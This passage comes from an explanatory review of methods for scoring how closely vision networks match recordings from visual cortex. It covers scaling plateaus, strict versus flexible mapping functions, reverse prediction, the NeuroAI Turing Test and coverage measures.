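| Training operations | Neural score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²² | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The last thousandfold increase in compute adds 0.04 to the neural score and 0.21 to the behavioural score. The last row probably lies beyond the range of the trained networks, so its scores assume that the fitted curves continue. Adding training images helped more than adding parameters, and scale helped the higher visual areas most.

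A 2026 study from the same laboratory, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, extended this to eight datasets, including NSD, TVSD and THINGS-fMRI, using ridge regression. Scores levelled off with scale in all of them. Scores differed sharply between architectures when training images were scarce and converged when they were plentiful, which helps explain why comparisons of large pretrained models find such small differences. Average scores still rose with object-recognition accuracy, but by less and less among the most accurate models. Linsley and colleagues instead reported a decline, but both studies imply that improving a vision model no longer reliably leads to a much higher score.

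The plateau may not be a limit of the networks alone. *Multimodal Scaling Laws* also varied the number of images used to fit the linear map, and scores rose steadily in every dataset as the number increased. Extending the curves to unlimited images gives scores of about 0.8 for NSD, above 0.9 for TVSD and 1.0 for THINGS-fMRI. These are extrapolations, and the one for THINGS-fMRI is far above the linear map's current score of 0.46.

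Replacing the linear map with an attention-based one also raised the noise-corrected score, from 0.80 to 0.85 on TVSD and from 0.69 to 0.72 on NSD. The study's map was similar to that of Adeli and colleagues, but its attention part was shared between subjects. Fine-tuning the networks on brain recordings had a smaller effect. For a small vision transformer, it raised the average score from 0.529 to 0.535 and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 78.3% to 76.9%.

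Feather and colleagues see the plateau in scores as evidence for the method, because a score that rewarded any large, flexible model should have kept rising as models grew. Instead, the big gains came with advances in AI such as deeper networks and better ways of learning without labels. But scores can also plateau when a benchmark's data can no longer separate good models from better ones.

### Stricter and looser maps

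If linear maps are too flexible, a stricter mapping might work better. The strictest option pairs each model unit with a single neuron. Soft matching is less strict: it lets a unit split its match among several others, so it can compare populations of different sizes. Sparse regression is looser, and ridge regression is looser still.

Thobani and colleagues propose an empirical way to choose the mapping functions. Two people's brains differ neuron by neuron, so even mapping one brain onto another requires some flexibility. The team defines the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that still maps responses between subjects as accurately as possible, and recommends using the same functions to compare a model with a brain.

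A good map has to predict the same area in another subject well and other areas poorly. They measure this with a silhouette score:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Here *a* is the average dissimilarity between an area's responses and those of the same area in other subjects, and *b* is the average dissimilarity to other areas. Suppose dissimilarity is 1 minus the prediction score.

| Map | Same area | Other areas | Silhouette |
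|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Intermediate | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Very flexible | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The very strict map fails because it matches an area poorly even to the same area in another brain, and the very flexible one fails because it can match almost any area to any other.

On NSD, Thobani and colleagues predicted each person's responses from each other person's in seven visual areas. Ridge regression predicted best and separated the areas best, while soft matching did worst on both. Ridge scores also tracked most closely how far apart two areas are in the visual hierarchy. In recordings from 31 mice, soft matching again did worst, and a map that approximately accounts for the neurons' activation function predicted somewhat better than ridge regression. In comparisons between simulated networks, a seven-layer nonlinear map predicted well but separated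 the networks' layers poorly.

This is the best available reply to the objection that ridge regression is too flexible, but it has limits. Han and colleagues saw ridge regression make mistakes in telling one V1 model from another, which is a different task from telling V1 from V4. The human data also covered only 1,000 images, too few to test a highly flexible map.

Two brains can predict each other, so a model that resembles a brain should both predict the brain's responses and be predictable from them. Suppose half of a model's 1,000 features match the brain's responses and the other half are unrelated to them. A map from model to brain gives the unrelated features small weights and may still score well. A map from brain to model reveals the mismatch because it fails to predict those 500 features.

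In the NSD tests, this reverse direction separated models that the usual direction could not. For example, topographic networks learn under a constraint that keeps units with similar responses close together on a simulated sheet of cortex. Ridge regression from model to brain barely distinguished them from ordinary networks. From brain to model, it scored topographic networks with a constraint of intermediate strength clearly higher, and other evidence had already favoured these networks. The reverse direction is also biased, because a recording that misses many neurons cannot predict features the brain does have. Thobani and colleagues leave this bias to future work.

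Reverse prediction addresses features the brain lacks, but leaves open how much weight each shared feature deserves. *Representation Biases* describes how trained networks represent some features more strongly than others for reasons such as the features' simplicity or frequency in the training data. Language models, for example, represent many nonlinear features only weakly. Such biases could distort comparisons with brains. Ridge regression is sensitive to them because it shrinks weakly represented features most.

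### Another brain as the standard

The noise ceiling may be an unreasonable target if another member of the same species falls short of it. Feather and colleagues propose instead that a model should match a brain as closely as another brain does. They call this the NeuroAI Turing Test, and they also require a complete model of an organism to match the organism's behaviour.

The calculation compares the similarity of every subject's responses to every other subject's with the similarity of the model's activations to each subject's responses. Both sets of scores need correction for the reliability of the responses and of the predictions. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets and the model is not systematically less similar to the subjects than they are to one another.

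A model with a noise-corrected correlation of 0.54 is far from the noise ceiling, but if another monkey's recordings reach 0.60, the model is at 90% of the level of a second brain. Feather and colleagues put current models at roughly this level for the IT recordings in Brain-Score and for human fMRI responses to natural images. They conclude that the field needs harder datasets more than further small gains on these. Models still predict responses much less well than another brain does in the auditory cortex and in a frontal area that monkeys use when predicting how objects will move.

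The standard is easy to pass with poor data. If the second animal's recording contains few neurons, it predicts the first animal badly, and a mediocre model can do just as well. Feather and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend measuring how brain-to-brain scores change as neurons and images are added. If the scores are still rising, the measured score is a lower bound. They also note that a model might beat a second brain legitimately, by resembling the average brain more closely than any individual does.

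Having few subjects is also a problem, because passing depends partly on the test not finding a difference. Two monkeys give two brain-to-brain scores, one in each direction, and two model-to-brain scores. Even if the model's scores are the two lowest, a one-sided permutation test gives *p* = 1/6, since there are six ways to pick two scores out of four, so no model could fail at the usual threshold of 0.05. An interval for the gap between the model and the second brain would be more informative than a pass.

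*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* measures how well a model recovers each reproducible dimension of the brain's responses, then runs the same check on other people's brains. It finds these dimensions in V1 to V4 by predicting one half of a person's repeats from the other half. Its measure, called coverage, is 1 if the predicted patterns fully contain a dimension and 0 if they miss it entirely.

On average, three dimensions accounted for 89% of the reference's weight. Another person's brain covered 96% of the leading dimension and 87% of the first ten, weighted by importance.

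The study found 29 pairs of networks, one trained and one untrained, with the same architecture and prediction scores within 0.01 of each other. The trained network's average coverage was 0.15 higher, although its prediction score was only 0.002 higher. Among pairs of human brains matched in the same way, nine in ten differed in coverage by less than 0.035. The difference between networks exceeded 0.035 in 23 of the 29 pairs, and the trained network had the higher coverage in 21 of them.

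So two networks can tie in neural predictivity and still differ in a more detailed comparison, and here the difference mostly favoured the network trained for vision. The analysis stops at V4, and each map was fitted on only 309 images. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* also cites a 2026 study by Höfling and colleagues in which models with similar scores in each area differed in whether they reproduced the relationships between areas in real brains.
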